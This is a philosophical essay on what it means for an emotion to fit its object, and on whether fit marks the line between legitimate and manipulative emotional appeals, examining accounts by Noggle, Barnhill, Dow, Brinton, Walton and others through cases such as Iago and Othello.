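# Fitting emotions and the line between legitimate and manipulative emotional appeals

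## What does it mean for an emotion to fit a situation?

An emotional appeal is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by arousing an emotion in them, as when a charity shows photographs of hungry children or a politician tells stories about crime. Most people think that some of these appeals are honest and others manipulative, and one family of philosophical theories draws the line by asking whether the emotion suits the situation. Shouting to frighten people off a bridge does them no wrong if the bridge is about to collapse. If the bridge is sound, their fear does not *fit*, and on these theories that makes the shout manipulative. The theories therefore depend on the idea of fit, which philosophers of emotion developed mostly for other purposes, such as explaining what emotions are and how they relate to values.

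Suppose Ruth has arranged to have dinner with Colin on Friday. An hour beforehand, he messages her to apologize and say he can't make it. Ruth is a little annoyed. She mentions it to her friend Judith, who says that Colin has no respect for anybody's time and that Ruth ought to be furious with him.

Judith is the persuader here and Ruth is the target. The emotion is anger, and its object, the thing it is about, is Colin's cancelling the dinner. An emotion fits when its object merits it, as danger merits fear and wrongdoing merits anger, so Ruth's anger fits if Colin wronged her by cancelling. An emotion can fail to fit in kind or in strength. If Colin's mother had just gone into hospital, anger would be the wrong kind of emotion, and concern would fit better. If Colin couldn't be bothered to go out, Ruth has some cause for annoyance, but fury is probably too strong. *Affective Engagement*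 (Pál-Wallin, 2025) gives a similar pair of examples. One person is terrified of a cocker spaniel puppy, which merits no fear, and another flies into a rage at a friend whose twenty-minute lateness for lunch merits irritation but not rage.

Why look for danger in the case of fear, and not for novelty, say, or ugliness? The usual answer is that each type of emotion goes with a particular property, which philosophers call its formal object. People fear snakes, job interviews and global warming, and what these have in common, as far as fear goes, is that they threaten something. Sadness goes with loss in the same way, and anger with offence. Magalotti and Kriegel, in *Emotion, Epistemic Assessability, and Double Intentionality*, explain how this helps when somebody wants to know whether an emotion gets things right. If Joe is afraid of a snake, the snake is the item to examine and danger is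 what to examine it for. (Moods such as gloom or cheerfulness have no particular object, so it is much less clear what one would examine.)

### What fit is not

People give all sorts of reasons for and against feeling something, and many of those reasons have no bearing on fit.

Usefulness is the easiest to separate from fit. Pál-Wallin imagines a hiker who comes face to face with a growling brown bear. Fear fits, assuming she wants to go on living, but it may also spoil her chances of getting away, in which case she would be better off without it. An emotion can also be useful without fitting. In an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, the philosopher Justin D'Arms describes laughing at the boss's joke at a party and realising afterwards that the joke was weak. The laughter was sincere and pleased the boss, but the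 joke did not merit it. In a more extreme example, which Pál-Wallin borrows from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, an evil demon will kill you unless you admire him. The threat gives you an excellent reason to admire the demon but does not make him any more admirable. Similarly, a burst of anger might finally get Ruth to drop an unreliable friend, and she might be happier afterwards, but that would not show whether Colin did her any wrong.

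Morality is harder to keep apart from fit. According to Yao, D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in 2000 that whether an emotion is morally proper and whether it is fitting are logically distinct matters. They used the term "moralistic fallacy" for concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be bad to feel it, or that it does fit because it would be good to. D'Arms's standard example is a cutting joke at your friend's expense. A good friend would be angry and wouldn't laugh, but the joke may still be funny. Similarly, if you have to clean a young soldier's disfiguring wound, it would be better for his sake to feel no disgust, but the wound is still disgusting. Tappolet (2024), in *Replies*, agrees that a cruel joke can be amusing, so that amusement would be correct but somewhat heartless. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of D'Arms and Jacobson's book *Rational Sentimentalism*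 applies the point to racist and sexist jokes, arguing that there may be reasons of fit to be amused by one and moral reasons not to be.

The example of envy may persuade readers who resist the point about jokes. The ugliness of envy doesn't show that it involves an error, though people draw that conclusion. D'Arms says envy is concerned with whether someone else's having a good thing leaves you worse off, and when your rival wins the award you wanted, perhaps it does. To show that the envy is mistaken, one would have to show that your rival's win doesn't leave you worse off.

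It is particularly easy to confuse whether anger fits with whether it is right to be angry, because anger is itself about wrongdoing, which makes both questions moral ones. Whether anger at Colin fits depends on whether he behaved badly, not on whether Ruth would behave badly by being angry. She might believe in turning the other cheek, but as D'Arms remarks, that does not show that nobody has wronged her. Pál-Wallin gives the example of a partner who promised to collect you from the airport but forgot and went drinking with friends. Your anger fits, but it may still be wrong to be angry if your partner is so sensitive about letting people down that your anger would cause them a month of agony.

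Whether an emotion fits is also separate from whether the person has good evidence for it. Magalotti and Kriegel imagine two complaints about jealousy. One is that a woman's jealousy is irrational because it will only tear her and her partner apart, which is a complaint about its effects. The other is that a man's jealousy is irrational because all his partner did was smile at the waiter, which is a complaint about his evidence. Suppose the man's partner is in fact having an affair with the waiter, but he has only the smile and a hunch to go on. His jealousy fits, because the affair is real, but it lacks what we can call evidential warrant, because nothing he knows supports it. Jealousy can also have evidential warrant without fitting, as when a man's partner is faithful but he has convincing forged letters that seem to prove an affair.

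In *The fittingness of emotions*, Naar (2021) quotes a similar example from the philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni. Bernard is elated because a notoriously unreliable informant has told him that his wife's health is much better, and she really is well. Deonna and Teroni say his elation is correct "by chance perhaps" but still unjustified. Most of us would hesitate to call it simply appropriate or simply inappropriate. I think this hesitation is a sign that the everyday word "appropriate" covers both whether his wife is well and whether Bernard has good reason to believe it.

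### Three accounts of the relation

The definition so far relies on the word "merits", and philosophers disagree about what it means. The most common view in the philosophy of emotion is that an emotion represents its object as being a certain way, and fits when the object is that way. Tappolet, a leading defender of this view, holds that fear of a harmless little spider is mistaken in much the same way as a visual experience that shows a thing in the wrong colour. *Emotion, Value, and the Normativity of Fittingness* (Lewis 2024) gives a precise statement of this view in order to criticise it. On that statement, a person's emotion toward an object fits if and only if it represents the object as having some evaluative feature to some intensity, and the object has that feature to that intensity. For example, Fred's fear of a dog fits if the dog is dangerous, and as dangerous as his fear represents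 it to be. The formula is attractive because it covers both the kind and the strength of an emotion, and because it makes fit resemble truth, which is a familiar idea.

Naar thinks that the likeness to truth is misleading. He argues that when people call someone worthy of admiration, they mean that what she has done counts in favour of admiring her, whereas the truth of a proposition does not itself count in favour of believing it (evidence does). He also argues that an unfitting emotion involves a mistake beyond misrepresentation. A person can wrongly take a saucer of mud to be valuable without wanting it, and if she goes on to want it, she makes a further mistake. In cases like Bernard's, it makes sense to say that admiration is appropriate from the admirer's standpoint and inappropriate given the facts, but it makes no sense to say that a belief is objectively true and subjectively false.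 Finally, actions can also be appropriate. An insult may merit retaliation as well as anger, and retaliation does not represent anything. Naar concludes that fit is a normative relation that concerns which responses an object supports, beyond whether those responses are accurate.

The argument about perspective assumes that the everyday word "appropriate" has a single meaning, and a defender of accuracy can reply that it sometimes means fit and sometimes evidential warrant. The argument from the further mistake seems harder to answer. Naar says only that the four arguments together make a good cumulative case and shift the burden of proof.

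Lewis has a different worry, which is that accuracy is all or nothing, whereas fit seems sometimes to permit an emotion and sometimes to demand it. Michael Jordan is a tremendously admirable athlete, but a fellow basketball player who admires him only mildly is hardly to blame. If a stranger gives you a kidney, though, gratitude is required, and faint gratitude isn't enough. Tappolet replies that even if this is right, it shows only that there are two assessments to make. An emotion could be accurate or inaccurate, and there could also be norms about when one may or must feel it. Similarly, it can be prudent to believe that you will pass an exam, but that doesn't affect whether the belief is true. She doubts that fit can be merely permissive, but grants it for the sake of argument.

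The choice between these views has a limited effect on how we judge emotional appeals. On both, the puppy merits no fear and the forgetful partner merits anger. They differ over people who feel *less* than the facts would support. If anger at a small slight is optional, Ruth makes no mistake by shrugging it off, and Judith can truthfully say that Ruth has every right to be angry, but not that she ought to be. If fit is only accuracy, Judith cannot draw this distinction.

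Pál-Wallin makes a more radical change. He regards emotions as ways people express what they care about and are committed to, and he argues that whether an emotion fits depends partly on facts about the person who has it. An example from Magalotti and Kriegel shows the appeal of this view, though they use it for another purpose. Bob is happy that the Red Sox won. Alice objects that he doesn't even like baseball. Bob explains that his cousin plays for the team, and Alice drops the objection. The win merits Bob's happiness because of who Bob is. Likewise, a chipped mug may merit grief when it breaks if it was your grandmother's, but not if it came with the flat.

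If fit depends on the person, there is a danger that whatever someone happens to feel will count as fitting. D'Arms tests this with the case of a teenager who is convinced that being gay is no worse than any other orientation but still feels deeply ashamed because his family and society condemn it. His shame is real, but it does not fit. A theory that based fit on whatever he currently feels would get this wrong. Pál-Wallin can avoid the mistake because he bases fit on the full range of a person's cares and commitments, which includes the teenager's considered view of himself. A teenager who had wholly absorbed his family's view would be harder for him to account for. The accuracy theorist can also account for the case of Bob's cousin by saying that the win is good *for Bob* and that his happiness represents it as such. The disagreement may therefore be narrower than it looks, and any sensible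 test of fit will have to consider what the target has at stake.

The demon example suggests that fit is not simply a matter of having good reasons to feel something, because the threat is a good reason to feel admiration but does not make admiration fit. *Fittingness and Other Normative Categories* (Ó Maonaile, 2025), a doctoral thesis, defends the view that no more basic notion can explain fit, including value and the balance of reasons. We can use the notion of fit without settling this, as people use the notion of truth without a theory of it.

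### A step-by-step check

The common ground among these theories is enough for a rough procedure.

1. Name the object of the emotion.
2. State what the emotion presents that object as being.
3. Compare this with the facts, including facts about what the person has at stake.
4. If the kind of emotion is right, compare its strength with how much of the relevant feature the object has.

Ruth was annoyed about a cancelled dinner, but Judith talked about Colin's lack of respect for anybody's time. That is a claim about his character, and it covers many occasions when Ruth was not present. Anger at the cancellation and anger at Colin's character have different objects, so one could fit while the other does not. Suppose the object of Ruth's anger is the cancellation.

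Anger presents the cancelling as a wrong that Colin did to Ruth. Whether it was one depends on why he cancelled and what he knew. If his mother was in hospital, no amount of anger fits. If he cancelled to accept a better invitation, he slighted Ruth, and some anger fits. What Ruth had at stake also matters. If Friday was the anniversary of her father's death, and Colin knew that she did not want to spend it alone, sending the same short message was much worse.

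An emotion's strength also has to fit the situation. Someone who cancels an ordinary dinner with an hour's notice and an apology seems to merit only irritation and perhaps a sharp reply, even if they cancelled for a better invitation. Fury would better suit a cancelled anniversary dinner. These judgments are rough, and how exact they could ever be is a hard question.

On Friday evening Ruth cannot finish the check, because Colin's message gave no reason and Judith does not know it either. If Ruth becomes angry on Judith's word, and it later turns out that Colin was at a party, her anger will have fitted the situation, but she will have had almost no evidence for it, as with the jealousy over the waiter.

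Learning the reason might not end the argument. Suppose Ruth and Judith both know that Colin was just tired. They could agree on every fact about the evening and still disagree about whether cancelling a dinner because you are tired wrongs the other person. D'Arms similarly observes that people can agree on how likely children are to get a concussion from heading a soccer ball, and on how much harm it does, but still dispute whether the practice is *dangerous*. In his view, they are then disputing whether it merits fear, and a survey of what people actually fear would not settle that. The third step of the check, comparing the emotion with the facts, therefore also requires a value judgment.

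## Why might fit separate an honest emotional appeal from a manipulative one?

Suppose now that Judith had known all along where Colin was. In one version he was at the hospital with his mother, and Judith told Ruth to be furious anyway because she wanted the friendship to end. In another he was at a party, and Ruth, who always makes excuses for him, was about to lend him money. Judith could use the same words and tone in both versions, hoping to make Ruth just as angry. Most people would say she manipulates Ruth in the hospital version but is being a good friend in the party version.

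A simple rule won't separate honest emotional appeals from manipulative ones. Forbidding them all, a rule with a long history among logicians, would also forbid much ordinary moral persuasion. *Pathos from Proof to Fallacy* quotes Isaac Watts, who in 1725 defined the "Address to the Passions" as an argument that works on the hearers' feelings instead of convincing their judgment. But the Golden Rule also appeals to feeling, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. Asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what he is about to do invites him to feel something, and it is hard to believe that this is always manipulative.

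The opposite rule allows any emotional appeal, perhaps provided that the persuader tells no lies. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and works on his jealousy until he kills her. Iago tells some lies, but he achieves much of this by hinting, asking leading questions and drawing attention to a misplaced handkerchief. A rule that forbids only lies would allow most of what makes him a byword for manipulation.

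### Three levers

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) looks for what makes an action manipulative, starting from eight cases that most people would call manipulation. They include a swindler who poses as a police officer, a man who sulks until his friend gives in, and Satan tempting Christ to turn stones into bread during his fast. Another is the story that B. F. Skinner's students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Deception can't be what unites these cases, because Christ really was hungry and the friend knew the sulker was upset.

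Noggle thinks manipulative acts are all attempts to lead someone astray. He pictures the target as a machine with three "levers" for belief, desire and emotion, each of which has ideal settings, or norms. Few people have ideal beliefs, desires or emotions to begin with, so acting manipulatively means trying to move a lever further from its ideal settings than it already is.

Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant to her situation. So someone can manipulate her with truths, either by raising a red herring or by burying her in so much detail that she loses sight of what matters. Desires should match what the person believes she has most reason to do. When Satan makes Christ want to eat, he makes Christ's strongest desire conflict with his belief that he should continue his fast.

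Emotions should be appropriate to the situation, and this norm is roughly what we have been calling fit. In Noggle's main example, Peter, Paul and Mary have planned a picnic, but Mary is forced to cancel. Paul dislikes Mary and would like Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her. Some sadness fits, because Peter has lost a pleasant afternoon, but anger doesn't, because Mary had no choice and did him no wrong. Paul could make Peter angry without saying anything false, by dwelling on how much trouble Peter took over the sandwiches.

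Iago gets Othello to believe that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and he stirs up the jealousy that would fit if she had been. Since Desdemona is faithful, the jealousy doesn't fit. By the end, though, Othello has some evidence, because the handkerchief has turned up in the possession of Cassio, his supposed rival. His position is a little like that of the jealous man with the forged letters, though his evidence is much weaker. If only evidential warrant mattered, Iago could have made his appeal more honest by planting better evidence. Noggle avoids this result by requiring that the beliefs behind an emotion be true.

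Noggle adds another norm for emotions. Following the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, he holds that emotions draw our attention to things, as fear draws it to an approaching tornado, and that they should do so only as far as those things matter to the situation. For example, Jill is anxious because her employer may be planning layoffs. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her about the layoffs so that she will be too rattled to hold out against him. Jill's anxiety may fit her prospects at work, but Jack's reminder is still manipulative because those prospects have nothing to do with the holidays. So on Noggle's account, an emotional appeal can be manipulative even when the emotion fits.

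### Why there is no list of manipulative techniques

An appeal can also move someone *towards* the right setting. Say you want me to give a famine in Rwanda the weight it deserves, so you describe the starving children there vividly enough to make me sad. Noggle thinks you obviously have not manipulated me. He calls this "non-rational counselling", and he also applies the term to behaviour therapy in which a psychologist conditions a patient to want what the patient already believes he has reason to want.

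The vivid description of the children and the talk of Peter's sandwiches use much the same technique, so Noggle rejects any attempt to define manipulation by listing manipulators' methods. Conditioning can be therapy or brainwashing. Bringing up a fact can be a useful reminder or a red herring, depending on which way the speaker means to move the listener.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with ten tactics that a man called Irving might use to get a woman called Tonya to change her plans. One is making her feel guilty, but the entry adds that this may not be manipulative if what she plans to do is seriously immoral. The same exception would have to apply to frightening her or making her ashamed. If most of the tactics are manipulative only when she lacks good reason for the feeling, then the technique alone doesn't show whether an appeal is manipulative.

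Noggle models the definition on lying. A liar tries to get you to believe what he thinks is false, and a manipulator tries to get you to feel, want or believe what he thinks is wrong for you (whether the persuader's own view is the right standard is disputed). In both cases the attempt is enough, so Paul has still acted manipulatively even if Peter shrugs and says that Mary couldn't help it. The parallel also suggests why manipulation is wrong. People aim to believe what is true and to act on their best judgment, and their emotions attach them to whatever they care about. A manipulator works against all this, and so treats the target as less than a person. Noggle allows that manipulation may sometimes be justified, for instance if it is the only way to eventually get someone into a better state.

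The comparison with lying misses some cases. In *Manipulation and Influence*, a doctoral thesis that defends and extends Noggle's account, Dunstan (2023) describes a television preacher who has warned for ten years that the end times are near, on a show that also sells emergency rations. If she thinks the warnings are false, she is trying to arouse a fear that she believes doesn't fit. But she may never have asked herself whether they are true, and then it is odd to say that she intends to lead anyone astray. Dunstan argues that the definition should also cover manipulation by what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

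### Self-interest and bad reasons

Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition keeps most of this but adds a condition. On her view, manipulation is directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that these fall short of their ideals "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or in ways that probably don't serve her interests in the present context. Barnhill thinks Noggle's version covers too much, because people can also fall short by being selfish. Suppose Colin has promised to help his sister move house, and a friend talks up a concert until he wants to go to that instead. Colin now cares more about his own pleasure than he should, even by his own standards. On Noggle's account, the friend has manipulated him. Barnhill denies that an appeal to someone's self-interest has to be manipulative, even if it makes him too self-interested.

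The word "typically" in Barnhill's account allows for manipulation that benefits its target. Suppose a man exaggerates the dangers of smoking so wildly that his brother panics at every cough and gives up cigarettes. The panic doesn't fit, but the brother is better off. If manipulation had to harm its target, this would not be manipulation, a conclusion few philosophers would accept. Barnhill can avoid it because panicking over nothing is typically bad for people even when it happens to help. A critic could reply that the verdict depends on how we describe the way the brother falls short, since being frightened off cigarettes is usually good for people.

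*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Barnhill's condition a slight modification of Noggle's view, which is fair as far as structure goes. But the condition makes more difference to a test based on fit, because Barnhill's definition requires us to ask both whether an emotion fits and whether it benefits the person who feels it. As we saw with the hiker and the bear, these are separate questions.

Claudia Mills, writing about politics in 1995, described a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". Suppose a politician tells one gruesome story about a burglary to make voters afraid of a neighbourhood that he knows to be safe. Mills can object that he passes off a single story as good evidence of danger, and Noggle that he is trying to arouse a fear that doesn't fit. Unlike Noggle's account, Mills's 1995 account doesn't cover the sulking friend, who offers no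 reasons at all. Noggle remarks that such people are frustrating partly because they have stopped trying to persuade by reasons, good or bad. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Mills later broadened her account to match his.

### Can an emotion be a good reason?

Noggle thinks the appeal on behalf of the starving children is harmless but still calls it non-rational. Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, gives emotion a larger role. He begins with two principles that he finds hard to give up. PROPRIETY says that persuasion should convince people on grounds that help to justify what they come to accept. ANTI-AUSTERITY says that persuasion does not have to be dispassionate. The two conflict if emotions can't justify anything, and people then tend to drop ANTI-AUSTERITY. Dow thinks this would be a mistake, partly because a rule of calm debate favours white, middle-class men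 and marginalises people whose style of persuasion is more emotive.

Dow's example is the speech that Sojourner Truth, who had been born into slavery, gave to a women's convention in Akron, Ohio, in 1851. She said she had ploughed, reaped and chopped as much as any man. On Dow's reconstruction, this invites admiration for what women contribute, which supports indignation at how they are treated. She also makes fun of men who fear that women will take more than their share. The audience should conclude that opposing women's rights is unjust and absurd. Each emotion supplies a premise, because being indignant about how women are treated involves accepting that the treatment is unjust.

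This works only if the listeners actually draw the conclusion from the premises and the emotion itself rests on good grounds. They must also be committed to what their emotion presents as true, unlike a reader who pities Anna Karenina while knowing that she never existed. Dow uses an argument from the philosopher Michael Brady to show that an emotion is not additional evidence for what it presents as true. If a bull with sharp horns is charging at you, the horns and the charge are reasons to think it dangerous, and your fear is not a further one. Similarly, the audience's indignation adds nothing to the case that women are treated unjustly. It only passes on whatever support it gets from the facts about ploughing and reaping.

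One might object that in that case the beliefs do all the justifying and the emotion merely accompanies them. Dow replies that this doesn't account for our sense that the emotion itself persuades people. He adds that if the emotion serves to hold the belief in place, we still need to know what makes that legitimate. Dow's appeal to our sense of what persuades people is not very strong, and he admits that whether audiences reason in this way is an empirical question. But the defence of Truth's speech doesn't depend on the answer. Even if beliefs do all the justifying, indignation might lead listeners to give the injustice the weight it deserves, which is Noggle's defence of the appeal about Rwanda.

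Dow's principles test for evidential warrant. If Judith works Ruth into a fury without knowing why Colin cancelled, she violates PROPRIETY even if the anger turns out to fit. In the case of the forged letters, the jealousy doesn't fit, but if the forgery is good enough, PROPRIETY by itself may not rule out the forger's appeal. It seems that an honest persuader has to care about both fit and evidential warrant.

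### Anger and pity as arguments

Argumentation theorists, who study how people argue outside formal logic, came to similar tests through an interest in fallacies. Brinton (1988), in *Appeal to the Angry Emotions*, complains that logic textbooks treat emotional appeals either as bad arguments or as distractions from argument. He points out that people can give reasons for an emotion much as they do for a belief. Following Aristotle, he says that you give someone grounds for pity by showing that another person has suffered undeservedly.

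For appeals to anger, Brinton asks whether the reasons offered would, if true, justify the feeling and its intensity. He also asks whether they are true, as one would of any argument. This is close to the check we used on Ruth's anger, but applied to what the speaker says. Brinton thinks Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, grounded his appeal well in Britain in 1846 by making a long series of factual claims about how American slaveholders behaved. The Athenian politician Cleon is a harder case. In Thucydides' history, he stokes the Athenians' anger at the rebel city of Mytilene by pointing out that Athens had left it independent and treated it well. Brinton allows that an Athenian might find these adequate grounds for anger. But Cleon needed enough anger to get every grown man in Mytilene put to death, and it is a further question whether any degree of anger would make that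 an appropriate response.

Brinton says that such judgments are inexact but not arbitrary, and compares them to criticism of a work of art. He later suggested a standard for vivid language, quoted in *Shaming into Argumentation* (2006), that embellishment is perfectly appropriate when it makes us experience a situation as we would if we were there. This standard works well for the famine case, since most people who are unmoved by a famine have never been near one. It helps less with appeals about things nobody could witness, such as a risk or a trend.

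Douglas Walton, the best-known defender of emotional appeals in this tradition, works through fifty-six cases in *The Place of Emotion in Argument* (1992), from advertisements, political debates, union negotiations and elsewhere. He argues that we should judge each appeal on its merits, as reasonable, weak or fallacious, and that anyone who calls one a fallacy has to show it from the text and its context. For Walton, a fallacy is a misused technique that hinders a dialogue's goal, so what counts as one depends on the kind of dialogue people are having.

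In *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, a critical study of the book, Deigh agrees that many emotional appeals are sound but thinks this explanation of the bad ones is wrong. A negotiator might break a deadlock and satisfy both sides with an argument that begs the question, but the argument would still be fallacious. Similarly, if a negotiator frightens the other side with a danger that doesn't exist and they reach a deal sooner as a result, the fear serves the goal of the negotiation but still doesn't fit.

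Deigh prefers to distinguish inflated emotion from misplaced emotion. A defence lawyer who wants to keep a client out of prison might exaggerate how ill the client is. Illness is relevant, because prison is harder on the sick, but the lawyer is asking for more sympathy than the facts support. If the lawyer talks about the hard lives of the client's ancestors instead, the sympathy is misplaced, because their lives have no bearing on the sentence. Deigh also makes a good case that leaving emotion out is not always the safe course, because a flat description of truly wretched circumstances misleads by suggesting that they are not so bad.

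### Hidden influence and bypassed reason

Rival accounts of manipulation have more trouble with emotional appeals. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that guilt trips usually happen in plain view. When a man sulks to get his way, his friend can see what he is doing and still give in. Noggle's account covers this case because the man is trying to make his wishes count for more than they should, whether or not she notices. Others say that manipulation bypasses reason. If that means something like a subliminal message, the definition excludes even Iago, since Othello reasons a great deal, though badly, about the handkerchief. If it means any non-rational influence,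 it also condemns appeals to the Golden Rule. One can count some emotional appeals as rational, as Dow does, but then one needs a way to tell which ones are, and fit provides at least a partial one. Fit doesn't account for every kind of manipulation, however. A teenager who nags her parents until they buy her a new phone may only irritate them, which is a fitting response to nagging. Noggle has since proposed a broader account that is meant to cover this sort of pressure.

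## Whose judgment of fit counts?

Suppose a mutual friend tells Judith that Colin was at a party on Friday night, so she tells Ruth to be furious with him, and Ruth is. In fact he was at the hospital with his mother. Ruth's anger doesn't fit, but Judith believed it did. It isn't obvious whether Judith has manipulated Ruth or just given her bad advice.

Noggle sees three ways to settle cases like this. We could use objective norms, in which case Judith manipulated Ruth, because the anger does not in fact fit. We could ask which emotion the target thinks is right for her. Or we could ask which emotion the persuader thinks is right for the target, in which case Judith did not manipulate Ruth. Noggle chooses the persuader's view.

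He quickly dismisses objective norms because nobody has a procedure for working out which facts bear on a decision, and because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or annoyance, shame or regret, hope or worry. He doubts that there is an objective standard for emotions. This objection is weaker than it looks, because nobody has a procedure for working out what is true either, and that is no reason to doubt that some things are true. Disagreement about borderline cases also leaves many clear ones. For example, anger at a man who is sitting by his mother's hospital bed is unfitting.

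The main problem with relying on the target's judgment is that it may be poor, and manipulators take advantage of that. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, mentions people who are irrationally prone to guilt. Suppose a woman believes she should feel guilty whenever she disappoints anybody, and her brother uses this to borrow money from her. She thinks her guilt is fitting, so by this standard he hasn't manipulated her. The target may even be grateful. Noggle describes a dinner at which two people compete for the affection of a third. One brings up a new finding in the other's field, knowing that he will talk about it at length and annoy the person they both want to impress. He might well thank his rival for the information.

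### The parallel with lying, and knowing what you are doing

Noggle gives two arguments for using the persuader's view. The first compares manipulation with lying. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat does not lie. The second is that an objective standard has implausible results. On that standard, a person who told a sneaky lie to get her way could fail to count as manipulative merely because the lie happened to be true, and a person who told you something she thought was true and relevant could count as manipulating you. Noggle concludes that the persuader's view is the right standard for beliefs, and that symmetry favours using it for desires and emotions too.

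The appeal to symmetry is open to doubt. According to Werner, the philosopher Jason Hanna would give up the idea that lying and manipulating belong to the same family. One could also keep the parallel but draw a different conclusion. Werner points out that on some accounts a lie has to be false, as well as something the speaker believes to be false. If those accounts are right, the parallel suggests that a manipulator must arouse an emotion that he thinks doesn't fit and that really doesn't. Werner also notices that I can avoid lying just by not contradicting what I believe, whereas to avoid manipulating you I need a view about what you should feel, which is much harder to form.

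Noggle's second argument is that on either of the other standards, people would often manipulate without knowing it. Judith can be sure only of what she herself thinks Ruth should feel. Noggle says it makes little sense to prohibit people from doing something if they can't tell when they are doing it. On his standard, at least the persuader is always in a position to know.

But people do many wrong things without knowing it. They break promises by forgetting them, and hurt friends with careless remarks. We usually say they did these things and then excuse them. So Judith's ignorance may show only that we shouldn't blame her, not that she didn't manipulate Ruth. Werner reports that Hanna also denies that manipulation has to involve blame.

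Noggle's solution also has a drawback, since hardly anybody except the persuader can tell whether manipulation has taken place. In his example, Smith makes Jones very angry. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have on him. Noggle accepts this and recommends that we encourage people to examine their own intentions instead of setting up a system of blame. The philosopher Kate Manne, as Werner reports, has pointed out that this is much like the problem that led Noggle to reject the target's view, under which persuaders can't tell whether they are manipulating someone. Noggle could reply that it matters more for people to be able to avoid manipulating others than for others to be able to detect it.

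### Sincere persuaders and a lucky Iago

Suppose a racist tries to make his neighbour afraid of a family that has moved in across the road, because he sincerely believes that the neighbour should be afraid of them. Noggle accepts that, on his view, the racist does not act manipulatively. He still says that simply holding such beliefs can be highly immoral, and that a sincere racist may be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to be one. He thinks the vice here is racism, which calls for refutation and education. But if the racist succeeds, the neighbour fears harmless people because somebody played on his fears, and many of us would want to call him a victim of manipulation.

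Gillian Brock put to Noggle the less sinister case of a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion. Noggle replied that the advertiser's sincerity makes the influence non-manipulative, though it might still be immoral, and joked that there may be no such advertisers. His reply is stronger than the joke suggests, because an advertiser can be sincere about a product without being sincere about the emotion he uses to sell it. A man who sells burglar alarms may believe that his are the best on the market and still know that the masked intruder in his advert will frighten people far more than the local burglary rate warrants. By Noggle's standard, he is manipulating them. His advert would be non-manipulative only if he thought the fear was proportionate, as some sellers may, since they probably hear a lot about burglaries.

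In the opposite case, the persuader is insincere but happens to be right. Suppose Iago believes that Desdemona is faithful and works on Othello's jealousy just as he does in the play, but she has been having an affair with Cassio all along. Noggle defines manipulative action as an attempt, so for him Iago acts manipulatively, just as a liar still lies when his statement turns out to be true. The case is harder for the objective standard, because the jealousy fits. Defenders of that standard could say that Othello's evidence is still poor, so his jealousy lacks evidential warrant. But suppose also that Desdemona gave Cassio the handkerchief as a love token, and that Iago, who thinks Cassio picked it up by chance, points it out to Othello. Othello now has a true belief, decent evidence and a fitting emotion. A defender of the objective standard can say that Iago tried to manipulate Othello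 and failed, like someone who puts sugar in a rival's drink thinking it is arsenic. Noggle counts the attempt itself as manipulative action, so the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

### The objective standard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Hanna, in a 2015 article, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a 2016 book, as defenders of the objective standard. Sunstein's position in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) is more mixed. He counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation, and says that this standard is "best taken as objective, not subjective". He means that the test is whether the persuader has in fact engaged the target's deliberation, whatever the target thinks. But he also insists that manipulation requires someone who intends to influence, since otherwise cold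 weather could manipulate people.

Sunstein adds that the distinguishing mark of manipulation is often a justified sense of betrayal afterwards. Ruth might well feel betrayed if she learned that Judith had known about the hospital all along. If she learned that Judith had made an honest mistake, she might be annoyed, but betrayal seems too strong. So this sign seems to depend partly on what the persuader believed.

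On a purely objective standard, an honest persuader can count as a manipulator. Imagine a doctor who relies on the best research of the day to frighten a patient into giving up butter. The patient reads the research himself and agrees with her. Thirty years later, scientists find that the danger was tiny. On the objective standard, the doctor manipulated him. Werner finds it counter-intuitive that you could manipulate someone by moving him in a direction that you both sincerely think is right, perhaps after serious reflection. *Interpersonal Manipulation* adds that how hard it is to identify objective norms depends a lot on one's metaethics, that is, one's view of what values are and whether there are facts about them. People who think there are such facts will find Noggle's doubts less convincing, but they still have to account for the doctor's case.

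According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggests that we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this question. That seems plausible. People call a sulking child manipulative even when he believes he deserves more attention, and Noggle has to say they are wrong. They would probably also call the lucky Iago manipulative, and a defender of the objective standard has to treat that as an imprecise use of the word. If Barnhill is right, collecting more examples of what people say won't tell us which standard to use.

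### Can any sincere belief count?

Werner thinks the persuader's view has a deeper problem, which he illustrates with a nastier version of the sincere racist. A school principal talks down to a student from an oppressed group because he wants her to feel what he regards as a healthy fear of his own group's power. We can add that he also wants to stop her thinking clearly, since he believes it is her place to obey. If he is sincere, Noggle's standard seems to imply that he does not manipulate her.

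Werner also imagines Egon, who believes that the ideal state for other people is whatever state best serves Egon. Whatever Egon does to their emotions, he is moving them towards what he thinks is ideal for them, so by Noggle's standard he can never manipulate anyone. Egon is an extreme case, but most people are a little inclined to think that what suits them is good for others. The stronger this bias is, the less often they will count as manipulative by that standard. This seems backwards, since we expect self-centred people to be manipulative.

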